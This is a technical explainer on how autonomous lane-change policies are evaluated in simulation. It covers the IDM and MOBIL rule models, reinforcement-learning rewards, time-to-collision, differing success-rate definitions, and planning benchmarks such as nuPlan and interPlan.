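# Evaluating the safety and acceptability of autonomous lane changes in simulation

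## How an autonomous vehicle decides to change lanes

An autonomous vehicle changes lanes when its software chooses to leave one lane, finds room in the next and steers across. Human drivers do this with little thought, though not always well. *Automated Lane Changing Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (van den Haak, 2021) attributes roughly one crash in 20 and one road death in 200 to drivers who change lanes or merge badly. The manoeuvre is hard to automate because it depends on what other drivers do next. Many researchers now train programs to change lanes through trial and error in simulated traffic, and they often summarise the results as a success rate, the share of trials that meet a stated definition of success.

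### Five vehicles and a gap

Suppose the vehicle under test, or ego vehicle, is travelling at 25 m/s (90 km/h) on a motorway with two lanes in each direction and catching up with a truck. The truck is the ego vehicle's leader, and the car behind the ego vehicle is its follower. The lane the ego vehicle might move into, the target lane, has its own leader and follower with a gap between them. *Automated Lane Change Strategy using Proximal Policy Optimization-based Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Ye, Cheng et al., 2020) describes each situation by the state of these five vehicles. *Safe Reinforcement Learning of Autonomous Highway Driving* (Yan, Cui et al., 2026) uses the same five in its two-lane scenario and fills in an imaginary vehicle at the edge of the ego vehicle's range wherever a real one is missing.

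Deciding to change lanes is a separate task from carrying out the change. The decision covers whether to change lanes, when to go and which gap to take. Execution means steering and using the pedals so that the vehicle follows a smooth path into that gap. Van den Haak uses a scheme from the researcher Michon that sorts driving tasks by time scale. Route planning takes minutes to hours, manoeuvres such as overtaking take seconds, and steering and pedal movements take milliseconds.

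A designer can train one neural network to do everything from perception to steering, but van den Haak notes that such a network needs a lot of training data, must be retrained after every modification, and is hard to validate. The usual alternative is to have a learned rule, called the policy, pick the manoeuvre and a conventional controller carry it out. In the system that Ye and colleagues built, the controller sets the speed with a modified car-following formula, so a good part of what looks like learned driving was not learned. Anyone judging a test result needs to know which parts of the driving were learned, because the policy's decision may have been good but clumsily carried out, or bad but rescued by a cautious controller.

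The reason for a lane change also matters. The route requires a mandatory change, because the lane ends or the exit is approaching. A discretionary change is optional and improves speed or comfort. *Modelling Human Driver Behaviour in Highway Lane Change Interactions* (de Roodt, 2025) describes discretionary changes as more complex, since the driver has to judge whether the change is necessary, desirable and safe, while a mandatory change leaves only safety to judge. That is a reasonable account of the decision itself, but it omits the deadline for a mandatory change. Ye and colleagues simulate dense traffic on a stretch of motorway with 800 m to the exit. A policy that waits for a perfect gap there will miss the exit, whereas waiting to make a discretionary change loses only a little time. Good results on one kind of change are therefore weak evidence about the other.

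### The rule-based baseline: IDM and MOBIL

Researchers wrote lane-change rules by hand before they trained policies, and these rules are still the baseline that a learned policy has to beat. Hand-written rules also often control the simulated cars around the ego vehicle. One widely used pair is the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM), which sets a car's speed, and MOBIL, which determines whether it changes lanes.

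Treiber, Hennecke and Helbing (2000), in *Congested Traffic States in Empirical Observations and Microscopic Simulations*, used the IDM to reproduce traffic jams on German motorways. An IDM driver speeds up towards a preferred speed on an open road, and brakes when the gap ahead gets short compared with the gap that the driver would like to have. The acceleration of the vehicle is

$$\frac{dv}{dt} = a\left[1-\left(\frac{v}{v_0}\right)^{\delta}-\left(\frac{d^*}{d}\right)^{2}\right], \qquad d^* = d_0 + vT + \frac{v\,\Delta v}{2\sqrt{ab}}$$

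Here $v$ is the vehicle's speed, $v_0$ its desired speed, $d$ the bumper-to-bumper gap to its leader, and $\Delta v$ the closing speed (the vehicle's speed minus the leader's). The desired gap $d^*$ is the standstill distance $d_0$ plus the distance the vehicle covers in a desired time gap $T$, with a further increase when the vehicle is closing in on its leader. The constant $a$ is the maximum acceleration, and $b$ is the driver's comfortable braking deceleration. The exponent $\delta$, normally 4, determines how the acceleration falls as the vehicle nears its desired speed. For a "normal" driver, Kesting, Treiber and Helbing (2008), in *Agents for Traffic Simulation*, set $v_0$ to 120 km/h, $T$ to 1.5 s, $d_0$ to 2 m, $a$ to 1.4 m/s² and $b$ to 2.0 m/s².

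When the gap becomes too small, the formula produces braking harder than $b$, which keeps an IDM vehicle from hitting its leader. This hard braking also causes a flaw that matters for lane changes. *An Open-Source Microscopic Traffic Simulator* (Treiber and Kesting, 2010) acknowledges that IDM drivers overreact when another car cuts in and leaves them a very small gap.

MOBIL, short for "minimizing overall braking induced by lane changes", builds on the IDM. For each affected vehicle it works out the acceleration twice, once with the ego vehicle in its present lane and once as though the ego vehicle had already moved. The safety condition protects the follower in the target lane:

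$$\tilde a_n \ge -b_{\text{safe}}$$

The incentive condition requires the change to be worth making:

$$\tilde a_c - a_c + p\,(\tilde a_n - a_n + \tilde a_o - a_o) > \Delta a_{\text{th}}$$

The subscript $c$ marks the vehicle considering the change (here the ego vehicle), $n$ its new follower in the target lane, and $o$ its old follower in the present lane. For each vehicle, $a$ is its current acceleration, and a tilde marks its acceleration after the change. The limit $b_{\text{safe}}$ is the hardest braking that the ego vehicle may force on the new follower, about 4 m/s² according to Kesting and colleagues. The threshold $\Delta a_{\text{th}}$ rules out changes for a trivial gain. The politeness factor $p$ sets how much the two followers count. At 0 the driver is purely selfish, and at 1 the followers' gains and losses weigh as much as the driver's own. Politeness can also lead a driver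 to move over for someone faster behind, which *Modeling lane-changing decisions with MOBIL* describes as a "pushy" driver inducing the car ahead to change lanes. The incentive condition applies to discretionary changes, while a mandatory change has to pass only the safety condition.

Numbers make this clearer. Suppose that the ego vehicle is 60 m behind the truck, which is doing 22 m/s, and that its follower is 50 m back at the ego vehicle's own 25 m/s. In the target lane the leader is 80 m ahead of the ego vehicle and the follower 60 m behind it, both at 30 m/s. The ego vehicle is 5 m long, and its driver and both followers are "normal". The IDM then gives these accelerations, in m/s²:

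| Vehicle | Ego vehicle stays | Ego vehicle changes | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ego vehicle | −0.53 | 0.96 | +1.49 |
| Follower in the target lane | 0.33 | −2.80 | −3.13 |
| Follower in the present lane | 0.08 | 0.55 | +0.47 |

The follower in the target lane would brake at 2.80 m/s², below the limit of 4 m/s², so the change passes MOBIL's safety condition. If that follower were 40 m behind instead of 60 m, it would brake at 6.90 m/s² and the change would fail. The left side of the incentive condition is 1.49 − 2.66$p$. *Automated Lane Change Decision Making using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Alizadeh, Moghadam and colleagues, 2019) uses a threshold of 0.1 m/s². With that threshold, a driver with $p$ = 0 changes lanes, and a driver with $p$ = 0.5 narrowly does too, at 0.16. With $p$ = 1 the left side is −1.17, so the driver stays behind the truck.

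MOBIL can therefore represent many kinds of driver, and a comparison with it means little unless its settings are known. Alizadeh and colleagues gave their baseline a politeness of 1 towards the new follower and 0.5 towards the old one. In the scene above, those weights give −1.41, so the car stays in its lane. A learned policy that overtakes in such a scene will look faster than the baseline partly because of the baseline's politeness settings.

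MOBIL also does not model the preparation for a lane change. Treiber and Kesting deliberately left it out, so the model only decides whether to change lanes immediately. It does not have the vehicle speed up slightly to line up with a better gap, as human drivers routinely do.

### Learning a policy by trial and error

In reinforcement learning, a program learns the rule for driving by practising, so nobody has to write it. The program trains over many episodes, each a simulated drive from a set start to a set end. After each action it receives a number called the reward, and it gradually shifts towards the actions that bring more reward over time. The learned rule, called the policy, is usually a neural network that turns observations into an action.

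The observations are mostly positions and speeds. The policy of Ye and colleagues receives 21 numbers: five for the ego vehicle (its position along the road, speed, acceleration, sideways position and sideways speed) and four for each of the other vehicles (distance from the ego vehicle, speed, acceleration and sideways position). These numbers tend to be more accurate than those a real car would have. Yan and colleagues, for example, read the surrounding vehicles' exact states directly from the simulator, without radar or lidar.

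The vehicle typically chooses among five actions: change left, change right, speed up, slow down, or carry on. Yan and colleagues use these five, as does highway-v0, a common test environment with four lanes and fifty other vehicles. According to *BXRL* (2026), the actions move a target lane or a target speed (20, 25 or 30 m/s) up or down a step, and two simple controllers turn the targets into smooth steering and acceleration. Ye and colleagues' policy has six actions instead. It can keep its lane, change lanes, or abort a change halfway and return, and it combines each of these with a choice of following the leader in its own lane or the one in the target lane. Following the target lane's leader early lets the ego vehicle match its speed to the gap before it moves over, a preparation step that MOBIL lacks.

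The reward has to include everything the designer wants, usually a mix of safety, speed and comfort. Alizadeh and colleagues give −50 for a collision, −5 for coming too close in time to another vehicle, −1 for each lane change and +50 for reaching the goal, plus a small term for speed. Ye and colleagues penalise jerk (the rate at which acceleration changes), lost time and closeness to other vehicles, with −100 for a collision. *PALCAS* (2026) takes 1.47 m/s² as the limit of comfortable acceleration. In the last two designs, the comfort term covers the ego vehicle's own motion but not the follower's braking, which MOBIL counts explicitly.

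The reward weights set trade-offs between outcomes, and these are not always ones a designer would defend. In Alizadeh and colleagues' scheme, ten close calls carry the same penalty as one crash. In highway-v0, a collision subtracts 1 point, while driving at 30 m/s in the right-hand lane earns 0.5 points per step. *New Spiking Architecture for Multi-Modal Decision-Making in Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) describes the standard episode as lasting 40 seconds, with one decision per second and an early end if there is a collision. A crash near the start therefore forfeits almost 20 points of future reward, but the penalty for a crash in the last second only cancels about two seconds of fast driving. If a policy's observations show how much time is left, training on this reward gives it little incentive to drive carefully at the end of an episode.

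Training itself can work in several ways. In Q-learning, which Yan and colleagues and Alizadeh and colleagues both use, the program keeps an estimate $Q$ of the total future reward for each action in each situation. After every step it moves the estimate for the action it took a little towards

$$r + \gamma\,Q_{\max}$$

where $r$ is the reward it has just received, $Q_{\max}$ is the highest estimate among the actions open to it in the next situation, and $\gamma$ is a discount between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Traffic has far too many situations to list, so a neural network supplies the estimates. During training the program mostly takes the action with the highest estimate and now and then tries another at random, since otherwise it would never find out what it was missing. Ye and colleagues use proximal policy optimization (PPO) instead, a method that adjusts the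 probabilities of the actions directly and limits how far each update can move them. Either way the early driving is bad: in their training runs, collisions fell from 20% to 2%.

Imitation learning does not use a reward. The program learns to copy human drivers from recordings, so it picks up habits that no one has to specify. Its weakness is that recordings of ordinary driving contain few emergencies, and Ye and colleagues call it costly and often impractical to collect data for every condition.

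Agents built on language models receive a description of the traffic as text. In *LA-RL* (Shu, Xu and colleagues, 2025), a prompt gives the task, some driving preferences, the permitted actions and the position and speed of each vehicle, and the model outputs a left change, a right change or neither. The model has general knowledge from its earlier training, but *LA-RL* still retrains part of it with PPO and a reward, and a separate planner does the steering. For a tester, much of the set-up is therefore the same as with any other policy.

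Testing begins in simulation because learning by trial and error involves crashes, which Yan and colleagues describe as fundamentally at odds with driving on real roads. Simulation is also quick and cheap, which de Roodt gives as the reason virtual testing is so widely used.

### Time to collision and required deceleration

A lane change can be dangerous even if it doesn't cause a crash, so evaluations need to measure how close the vehicles came to colliding. Time to collision (TTC) is the number of seconds until two vehicles would touch if neither changed speed. It is calculated by dividing the gap between them by the speed at which the gap is closing. Alizadeh and colleagues treat a TTC under 1.8 s as unsafe.

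Required deceleration is the constant braking that a following vehicle needs to avoid hitting the one ahead:

$$\frac{v^2}{2d}$$

In this formula, $v$ is the closing speed (the $\Delta v$ of the IDM) and $d$ is the gap. If the follower brakes at a constant rate $k$, the closing speed reaches zero after $v/k$ seconds, and in that time the gap shrinks by $v^2/(2k)$. Setting this equal to $d$ gives the formula for the smallest $k$ that avoids a collision. Treiber and colleagues state it for a stationary obstacle, but it also holds for a leader moving at constant speed.

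TTC and required deceleration can rank the same events differently. Required deceleration equals the closing speed divided by twice the TTC, so at a TTC of 4 s, a follower closing at 5 m/s needs about 0.6 m/s² of braking, and one closing at 20 m/s needs 2.5 m/s². Both measures also miss tailgating. A car 5 m behind its leader at the same speed has an infinite TTC and a required deceleration of zero until the leader brakes. The safe distance that Yan and colleagues use is stricter because it allows for a reaction time and assumes that the leader brakes as hard as it can.

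Required deceleration also differs from the braking that a simulated driver applies. In the worked example, the follower in the target lane is closing a 60 m gap at 5 m/s. Its TTC is 12 s and its required deceleration is 0.21 m/s², yet under the IDM it brakes at 2.80 m/s², about thirteen times as hard. This is because the desired gap at those speeds is 92 m, and an IDM driver brakes to restore that gap as well as to avoid a collision. When a report gives the braking that a lane change "forced" on the follower, the figure could be either one.

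The time to collision (TTC) also depends on how the gap is measured. In a sample prompt from Shu and colleagues, a vehicle is 8.4 m ahead of the ego vehicle, which is closing on it at 1.9 m/s. If the 8.4 m is measured from bumper to bumper, the TTC is 4.4 s. If it is measured between the centres of two cars 5 m long, the real gap is 3.4 m and the TTC is 1.8 s, which is at Alizadeh and colleagues' limit.

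## Define what counts as a successful lane change

Papers on automated lane changes use different numerators and denominators to calculate success rates. One paper reports a rate of about 4% and another reports 99.15%. Most of that gap comes from differences in what the researchers counted, so the two figures are almost no help in deciding which vehicle drove better.

### What the published rates count

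The 4% comes from *Automated Vehicle's behavior decision making using deep reinforcement learning* by Ye, Zhang and Sun (2018), a different team from the Ye and colleagues who wrote the motorway-exit study. Ye, Zhang and Sun trained a policy on a three-lane road in VISSIM, a commercial traffic simulator. At each decision, the policy could instruct the vehicle to change left, change right or keep its lane. If the gap was too small, the vehicle stayed in its lane and the policy received a penalty. The success rate was the number of completed changes divided by the number of instructions to change, so a "failure" was a blocked lane change rather than a crash.

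In the first 50 training episodes, the policy issued 267 such instructions per episode, and 3.2% of them succeeded. After 10,000 episodes, it issued 16 per episode, and 4.3% succeeded. The success rate alone does not show how much training changed the results. It changed little because instructions and completed changes both fell sharply, with completed changes dropping from about 8.5 per episode to 0.7. The average reward for a completed change rose from 2.29 to 6.50.

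The rate is also low partly because of what counts as an attempt. A human driver who waits two seconds for a gap and then moves over has made one attempt. A policy that decides ten times a second, as in the same paper's car-following runs, could log 19 refusals and one success in those two seconds, a success rate of 5%. If anything, the trained policy was too cautious. When it changed lanes, its new follower was on average 4.81 s behind, compared with 3.14 s and 1.71 s in recordings of human drivers on two US motorways, where the traffic was heavier.

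Ye and colleagues give their ego vehicle 800 m to reach its exit and count a run as successful if the vehicle gets into the target lane before the exit without a collision. This is probably the closest definition to what a passenger would mean by success. Their trained policy succeeded 99.15% of the time and collided 0.50% of the time. In the remaining 0.35% of cases, it presumably failed to reach the target lane in time. The number of trials behind these rates is unclear. The test consisted of 50 rollouts, or simulation runs of a fixed maximum length. If each rollout were one trial, every rate would be a multiple of 2%, which 99.15% is not, so the rollouts must have contained several lane-change tasks each. Without knowing how many, readers can't calculate a confidence interval for the result.

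Other papers do not require a lane change for success. *Knowledge Transfer from Simple to Complex* (Zhou, Huang and colleagues, 2024) counts an episode as successful if the ego vehicle drives one kilometre of three-lane motorway without a collision. Its best policy did so in 94.67% of 1,200 episodes. *SANDRA* (Lin, Illing and Althoff, 2025) applies a safety check to a language model's decisions and counts the scenarios that the vehicle completes without a collision. *Are LLMs The Way Forward?* (Anvar, Chen and colleagues, 2025) uses the same definition for episodes of simulated motorway driving. All three papers report collision-free rates, which would be easier to interpret under that name.

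Even collision-free rates are hard to compare with each other, because they depend on how long the vehicle has to survive. The scenarios of Lin and colleagues last 30 steps of 0.2 s, or six seconds. One kilometre at the average speed of Zhou and colleagues' best policy, 19.19 m/s, takes about 52 seconds. If the risk of a collision is the same in every second, a vehicle with a collision-free rate of $S$ over a time $t$ has a rate over a time $T$ of

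$$S^{\,T/t}$$

If the risk of collision is constant, 94.67% over 52 seconds is equivalent to 99.4% over six. DiLu, an earlier language-model driver that Lin and colleagues use for comparison, scored 93.3% over six seconds in their easiest traffic, which would become about 55% over 52 seconds. Constant risk is a crude assumption, since many of the six-second scenarios start with the ego vehicle already too close to the vehicle ahead, so the danger is concentrated at the start. But the conversion gives a rough idea of how much the length of an episode can affect its collision-free rate.

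The number of successes also depends on which collisions count as failures and whether bad driving without a crash counts as a success. Zhou and colleagues fail the ego vehicle for any collision, while some benchmarks fail it only for collisions it caused, so a vehicle that another car hits from behind can fail one test and pass the other. Lin and colleagues separately counted the steps in which the vehicle avoided a collision and obeyed three traffic rules, on safe following distance, needless hard braking and the speed limit. One version of their system had a success rate of 100%, but on average only 20.8 of its 30 steps met the stricter standard.

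### One hundred episodes, scored three ways

An invented example shows how far apart these definitions can be on identical data. Suppose an evaluator runs 100 episodes, each of which requires a lane change, and records the following outcomes:

| Outcome | Episodes |
|---|---|
| Change started and finished safely | 40 |
| Change started, then aborted safely | 2 |
| Change started, ending in a collision | 4 |
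| No change started, no collision | 52 |
| No change started, ending in a collision | 2 |

There are six collisions, so the collision-free rate is 94%. The vehicle did what the route required in 40 episodes, so the task success rate is 40%. It started 46 changes and finished 40 of them safely, so the success rate per attempt is 87%. All three are correct, and a paper could call any of them "the success rate". Leaving aborted changes out of the attempts raises the rate per attempt from 87% to 91%. Dividing by the number of instructions the policy issued, as Ye, Zhang and Sun did, gives 4% if there were 1,000 instructions.

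The rates also respond differently when the policy changes. Suppose one variant never starts a lane change and collides as often as the original policy did when it stayed in its lane (2 in 54 episodes), while another always starts one and does as well as the original policy did in its attempts.

| Policy | Collision-free | Task success | Success per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 94% | 40% | 87% |
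| Never changes lanes | 96% | 0% | undefined |
| Always attempts the change | 91% | 87% | 87% |

The policy that never changes lanes ranks first on collision-free rate and last on task success. The last row probably overstates the bold policy's performance, because the original policy may have held back in the 54 episodes where the gaps were worst. This kind of selection also distorts the success rate per attempt. A policy that tried only the ten easiest changes and completed them all would score 100%, even though it left 90 passengers in the wrong lane.

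Task success only makes sense for mandatory changes. If the changes in the example were discretionary, staying in lane might have been right in many of the 60 episodes without a completed change, and the 40% success rate would be neither good nor bad. An evaluator could instead count the episodes in which a stated rule, such as MOBIL with its settings given, would have called for a lane change. It is simpler to drop success as a measure for discretionary changes and report collisions alongside the time the vehicle gained over one that kept its lane.

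### How caution can pass for skill

The policy that never changes lanes has real counterparts. Anvar and colleagues compared a policy trained by reinforcement learning with two language models, Gemma3-12B and Qwen3-14B, that chose the actions directly. They tested each driver for 100 episodes in each of three simulated environments: a motorway, a simplified version of it that runs faster (highway-fast), and a merge. Every driver received the same four numbers, the ego vehicle's speed and the TTC in the left, current and right lanes, and chose among the usual five actions. Success meant finishing the episode without a collision. The researchers also reported the average number of lane changes and a speed score,

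$$\frac{\bar v - 20}{10}$$

where $\bar v$ is the average speed in m/s and the result is cut off at 0 and 1. The trained policy in the table had 50,000 steps of training.

| Environment | Driver | Collision-free | Speed score | Lane changes per episode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highway | Gemma3-12B | 91% | 0.07 | 0 |
| Highway | Trained policy | 89% | 0.68 | 4.47 |
| Highway | Qwen3-14B | 87% | 0.23 | 0.06 |
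| Highway-fast | Gemma3-12B | 94% | 0.05 | 0 |
| Highway-fast | Trained policy | 79% | 0.64 | 3.61 |
| Highway-fast | Qwen3-14B | 72% | 0.26 | 0.03 |
| Merge | Gemma3-12B | 75% | 0.14 | 0 |
| Merge | Trained policy | 73% | 0.74 | 1.07 |
| Merge | Qwen3-14B | 31% | 0.56 | 0.01 |

Gemma3-12B has the highest collision-free rate in all three environments, but it never changed lanes in any of them. Its 94% collision-free rate is therefore no evidence of how well it changes lanes, and its success rate per attempt is undefined because it made no attempts. On highway-fast, it averaged 20.5 m/s, while the trained policy averaged 26.4 m/s.

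Slow driving raised the success rate because of how the simulator sets up the traffic. Most of the other vehicles start ahead of the ego vehicle and go faster than its lowest speed, so if it slows down, the road around it soon empties. Anvar and colleagues point this out and conclude that the success rate alone is not enough to describe safe or effective driving.

The language models almost never changed lanes in 600 episodes, and the prompt makes it hard to believe that this was because lane changes were unnecessary. The prompt specified a speed of about 30 m/s when safe, and a preference for the safest lane when the TTC in the current lane was under 2 s and a neighbouring lane offered more than 3 s. In one sample situation, the TTC was 1 s in the current lane and 4 s in the right lane, and both models slowed down. This is a single hand-picked case, but it fits the overall pattern. Both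 are small models from 2025, so the results are a poor guide to how well the language models of late 2026 would drive, but the weakness in the metric applies to any driver.

The same applies to the trained policy. Between 20,000 and 50,000 training steps, its collision-free rate on the highway rose from 63% to 89%, while its lane changes fell from 9.01 to 4.47 per episode and its speed score from 0.83 to 0.68. Some of the improvement comes from better driving and some from changing lanes less often and driving more slowly, but these three averages don't show how much comes from each. To separate them, an evaluator would need to know how many of the collisions happened during lane changes.

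Zhou and colleagues had the same problem with CQL, a comparison method that learns from a fixed set of recorded driving. In testing, CQL always followed the vehicle ahead and never changed lanes, so they excluded it from the analysis and gave no success rate for it, but the rate can be estimated from their other figures. Their safety cost adds 1 point for a collision and smaller amounts for driving too close, and CQL's cost works out at about 0.04 per episode. CQL can therefore have collided in at most about 5% of episodes, so its success rate would have matched or beaten the winning policy's 94.67%. Excluding it was reasonable for a comparison of lane-changing policies, but this removed the only result that would have shown readers how high a vehicle can score under this definition without changing lanes.

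As further evidence, success rates in that study rose in denser traffic, where one would expect lane changes to be harder. The collision-free rate of a policy trained with standard PPO rose from 83.83% in medium traffic to 92.83% in dense traffic, and the winning policy's rose from 94.67% to 96.83%. Zhou and colleagues attribute the rise to fewer opportunities to change lanes, which led to fewer lane changes and fewer collisions. The average speeds of CQL and the winning policy were also nearly the same in dense traffic, at 14.88 and 15.02 m/s. A tester who saw only the success rates might conclude that the policies handle dense traffic especially well.

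A definition that requires the vehicle to reach the target lane penalizes caution, as an older result illustrates. Ye and colleagues compared their learned policy with two simple rules, one that changed lanes when the TTC was long enough and one that did so when the gap was large enough. For each rule, they tuned the threshold and reported the best performance.

| Driver | Task success | Collisions |
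|---|---|---|
| Learned policy | 99.15% | 0.50% |
| TTC rule | 92.62% | 6.31% |
| Gap rule, 10 m | 90.51% | 7.14% |
| Gap rule, larger gaps | below 70% | 0% |

With a larger required gap, the rule stopped colliding but failed to reach the target lane in more than 30% of cases. If success meant only avoiding collisions, this overcautious rule would score 100% and beat the learned policy's 99.5%, but it ranks last on task success. The comparison dates from 2020 and includes only single-threshold rules, so it is weak evidence about how learned policies compare with good hand-written ones. It still illustrates the trade-off between avoiding collisions and completing the lane change.

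Task success is also a flawed measure because it treats a missed exit and a crash as equally bad. A policy that misses 5% of its exits and never crashes has the same success rate as one that never misses an exit and crashes 5% of the time, though few people would consider them equally good.

A 100% success rate also doesn't distinguish a bold policy from a timid one. Two versions of the system that Lin and colleagues built both achieved this rate in the same traffic. One covered 113.6 m in six seconds and fell back on emergency braking in 3.8% of steps. The other, which also enforced traffic rules, covered 85.6 m and fell back on emergency braking in 25.9% of steps.

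### Whether planning benchmarks reward staying in lane

Larger benchmarks usually replace the success rate with a composite score, which might be expected to solve the problem. The best-known example is nuPlan, which Karnchanachari, Geromichalos and colleagues (2024) describe in *Towards learning-based planning*. It uses 1,282 hours of human driving from Las Vegas, Boston, Pittsburgh and Singapore as starting points for simulations. A planner, the software that chooses the ego vehicle's path, then takes over from the human driver. Its score in each scenario is

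$$m_1 m_2 m_3 m_4 \times \frac{5T + 5P + 4L + 2C}{16}$$

The four multipliers $m$ cover avoiding at-fault collisions, staying on the drivable area, making progress at all, and driving in the right direction. Each is 1 if its requirement is met and can drop to 0, which makes the whole score 0. The weighted average combines keeping an adequate TTC ($T$), progress along the route ($P$), obeying the speed limit ($L$) and comfort ($C$), each between 0 and 1.

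The formula has no term for lane changes, so it doesn't directly reward or penalize staying in lane. Staying in lane lowers the score only through lost progress, which is often small. If the ego vehicle in the earlier example stays behind the truck at 22 m/s when it could have driven at 25 m/s, it covers 88% of the distance it could have covered. With $P$ at 0.88 and everything else perfect, it scores 0.96.

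Overtaking would recover the missing 0.04, and on average it would be worth doing as long as the risk of an at-fault collision stayed below 3.75%. That is far more risk than would be acceptable for one lane change on a real road. The bias towards caution therefore comes mainly from the scenarios, which hardly ever make a lane change necessary, rather than from the formula itself.

Hallgarten, Zapata and colleagues (2024) demonstrated this in *Can Vehicle Motion Planning Generalize to Realistic Long-tail Scenarios?* Their main example is PDM-Closed, a rule-based planner that won the nuPlan competition. It follows the centre line of its lane and by design cannot change lanes, yet it scores 92 out of 100 on Val14, a widely used set of 1,118 nuPlan scenarios.

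They first looked for difficult lane changes in the existing data, starting with the 51 Val14 scenarios in which PDM-Closed scored below 60. Twenty of these had simulation faults, such as a vehicle that started off the road, and none of the 51 was a lane change that required interaction with other traffic. They then checked the scenarios labelled as lane changes in which the planner scored below 90. Each low score came from the planner getting stuck in a pick-up zone or driving slowly or uncomfortably. The human driver had changed lanes in the recording, but the route did not require it.

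Hallgarten and colleagues therefore built interPlan, a set of 80 modified nuPlan scenarios. In 30 of them, they moved the destination so that the vehicle had to change lanes in light, medium or dense traffic. The example they illustrate requires up to three lane changes. They also added a term to the weighted average, the share of required lane changes that the planner completed. *Perfect Prediction or Plenty of Proposals?* (2025), a comparison of planners, confirms that only interPlan has this term.

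The table gives the results for the 30 lane-change scenarios. The average score is the mean over the three traffic densities. The hybrid planner uses a language model (Llama-7B) to choose the manoeuvre and PDM-Closed to carry it out.

| Planner | Average score | Reached the goal lane | No collision |
|---|---|---|---|
| IDM | 61 | 0% | 100% |
| PDM-Closed | 62 | 0% | 100% |
| IDM with MOBIL | 54 | 52% | 80% |
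| Hybrid planner | 70 | 43% | 87% |

PDM-Closed scored 62 without ever reaching the goal lane, which was higher than the score of the planner that reached it most often. A planner that stays in its lane loses only part of the weighted average, whereas one that causes a collision scores zero for that scenario. This is defensible, since a crash is much worse than a missed turn, and one planner that did change lanes outscored PDM-Closed. But the overall score doesn't show that PDM-Closed failed every task, so Hallgarten and colleagues were right to report reaching the lane and avoiding a collision in separate columns.

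The collisions under IDM with MOBIL also show why an evaluation should record the causes of failed lane changes as well as their number. Some happened because the controller swerved back and forth while merging, and others because MOBIL wrongly predicted that vehicles coming from behind would brake. These faults, one in execution and the other in decision-making, need different fixes.

Researchers still use interPlan. *Flow Matching-Based Autonomous Driving Planning with Advanced Interactive Behavior Modeling* (2025) tests on a larger version with 335 scenarios, and *World Models as Adversaries* (2026) adds a set of rare situations but keeps the benchmark's scoring code unchanged. *nuPlan-R* (2025) instead reports a success rate next to nuPlan's composite score. The first figure to check in results from these benchmarks is the share of required lane changes that the planner completed.

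### The figures to report together

Reporting safety and success separately is a good start, as Wang, Zhang and Zhao (2021) did in *Benchmarking Lane-changing Decision-making for Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They ran several policies through 422 fixed scenarios in CARLA, a detailed driving simulator. Their safety rate is the share of scenarios without a collision, and their success rate is the share in which the vehicle ends up in a different lane from the one it started in. One policy, trained with A2C, was safe in 85.8% of scenarios and successful in 14.0%. It mostly stayed in its lane, which the safety rate alone would not have shown.

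Reporting success and safety rates separately can still mislead, because this definition of success does not exclude a crash. In two types of scenario (357 scenarios in total), the A2C policy never collided and never changed lanes. In two others (55 in total), it collided every time, and every run still counted as a successful lane change. The remaining type had ten scenarios and four successes. So at least 55 of the policy's 59 successes were crashes, and it changed lanes safely in at most four of the 422 scenarios (0.9%). Another policy, trained with a method called D3QN, had a higher success rate (95.7%) than safety rate (90.5%), which would be impossible if success required avoiding a collision. It changed lanes safely in between 86% and 88% of scenarios.

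The remedy is to sort every episode into exactly one outcome and publish the counts, as in the invented example. Anyone can then calculate whichever rate they need. A report on mandatory lane changes should give at least:

- the definition of a completed change, including the deadline, how long the vehicle must stay in the target lane, and which collisions count;
- the number of episodes, their length in seconds or metres, and how many required a lane change;
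- the number of changes that the vehicle finished safely, aborted safely, and started but ended in a collision;
- the number of episodes in which it started no change, with and without a collision;
- the average speed or travel time, and the number of lane changes per episode;
- the same figures for a control vehicle that follows its leader and never changes lanes, in the same episodes.

The control is very easy to run because it needs only the IDM. It matters even more for discretionary changes, where the time saved and collisions added relative to the control replace task success as the measures.

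## Choose the surrounding traffic

The same policy can score very differently in different traffic, even when the definition of success is fixed. Lin, Xie and Liu (2024), in *Autonomous vehicle decision and control through reinforcement learning with traffic flow randomization*, trained a policy on a simulated two-lane motorway and tested it for 1,000 episodes in each of several kinds of traffic. It avoided collisions in 100% of episodes in the traffic it had trained in, but in only 80.4% when the drivers around it were more varied and more aggressive. Because a success rate depends on both the policy and the traffic, a report has to describe both.

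The background traffic (all simulated vehicles other than the ego vehicle) can replay recordings of real roads, follow hand-written rules, imitate human drivers through a learned model, or learn alongside the ego vehicle. Replayed vehicles do the same thing whatever the ego vehicle does, while the other three kinds respond to it and are called reactive traffic.

### Replayed recordings

In a replay, the simulator moves each background vehicle along a real vehicle's recorded path at the recorded speed. *Driving is a Game* (2025), which tests a planner in three kinds of traffic, calls this the non-reactive setting. Because the speeds and gaps are real, a replay is a fair test of whether a policy recognises a gap or keeps a sensible distance for the first few seconds.

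Replaying recorded traffic is a poor test of lane changes, because the follower in the target lane cannot brake for the ego vehicle. If the ego vehicle enters a gap that a real driver would have widened by slowing down, the replayed follower hits it. *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (2026) describes some of these collisions as effectively unavoidable. Counting them all makes a policy look worse than it is, but ignoring every collision from behind would leave unsafe cut-ins unpenalized. A reasonable compromise is to calculate how hard the follower would have had to brake from the moment the ego vehicle entered its lane. If gentle braking would have been enough, the collision can be attributed to the replay rather than the policy.

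Replays also favour whatever the recorded driver did. If that driver changed lanes and the follower slowed down to make room, an ego vehicle that changes lanes at the same moment gets the gap automatically, but one that tries three seconds earlier may find no gap.

*nuPlan-R* shows the same problem with human driving. The benchmark replays a human driver's recorded path as though it were a planner, while the surrounding vehicles react. On a random set of scenarios, the same human driving scored 94.3 out of 100 among vehicles that a learned model controlled, but only 75.9 among IDM vehicles. This was presumably because the IDM vehicles strayed further from where the real ones had been, and the recording could not adjust.

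The choice of traffic hardly matters for some policies. *CaRL* (2025) reports that a policy trained by reinforcement learning scored 93.9 on nuPlan in replayed traffic and 93.1 in IDM traffic. But nuPlan's scenarios rarely require a lane change, so these scores are weak evidence that replays are good enough for testing lane changes.

### Rule-based traffic and the follower's reaction time

Rule-based vehicles follow models such as the IDM and, in some simulators, MOBIL. They take little compute, are easy to explain, and can run for hours. Evaluators can use them to test whether a policy can drive among vehicles that respond predictably.

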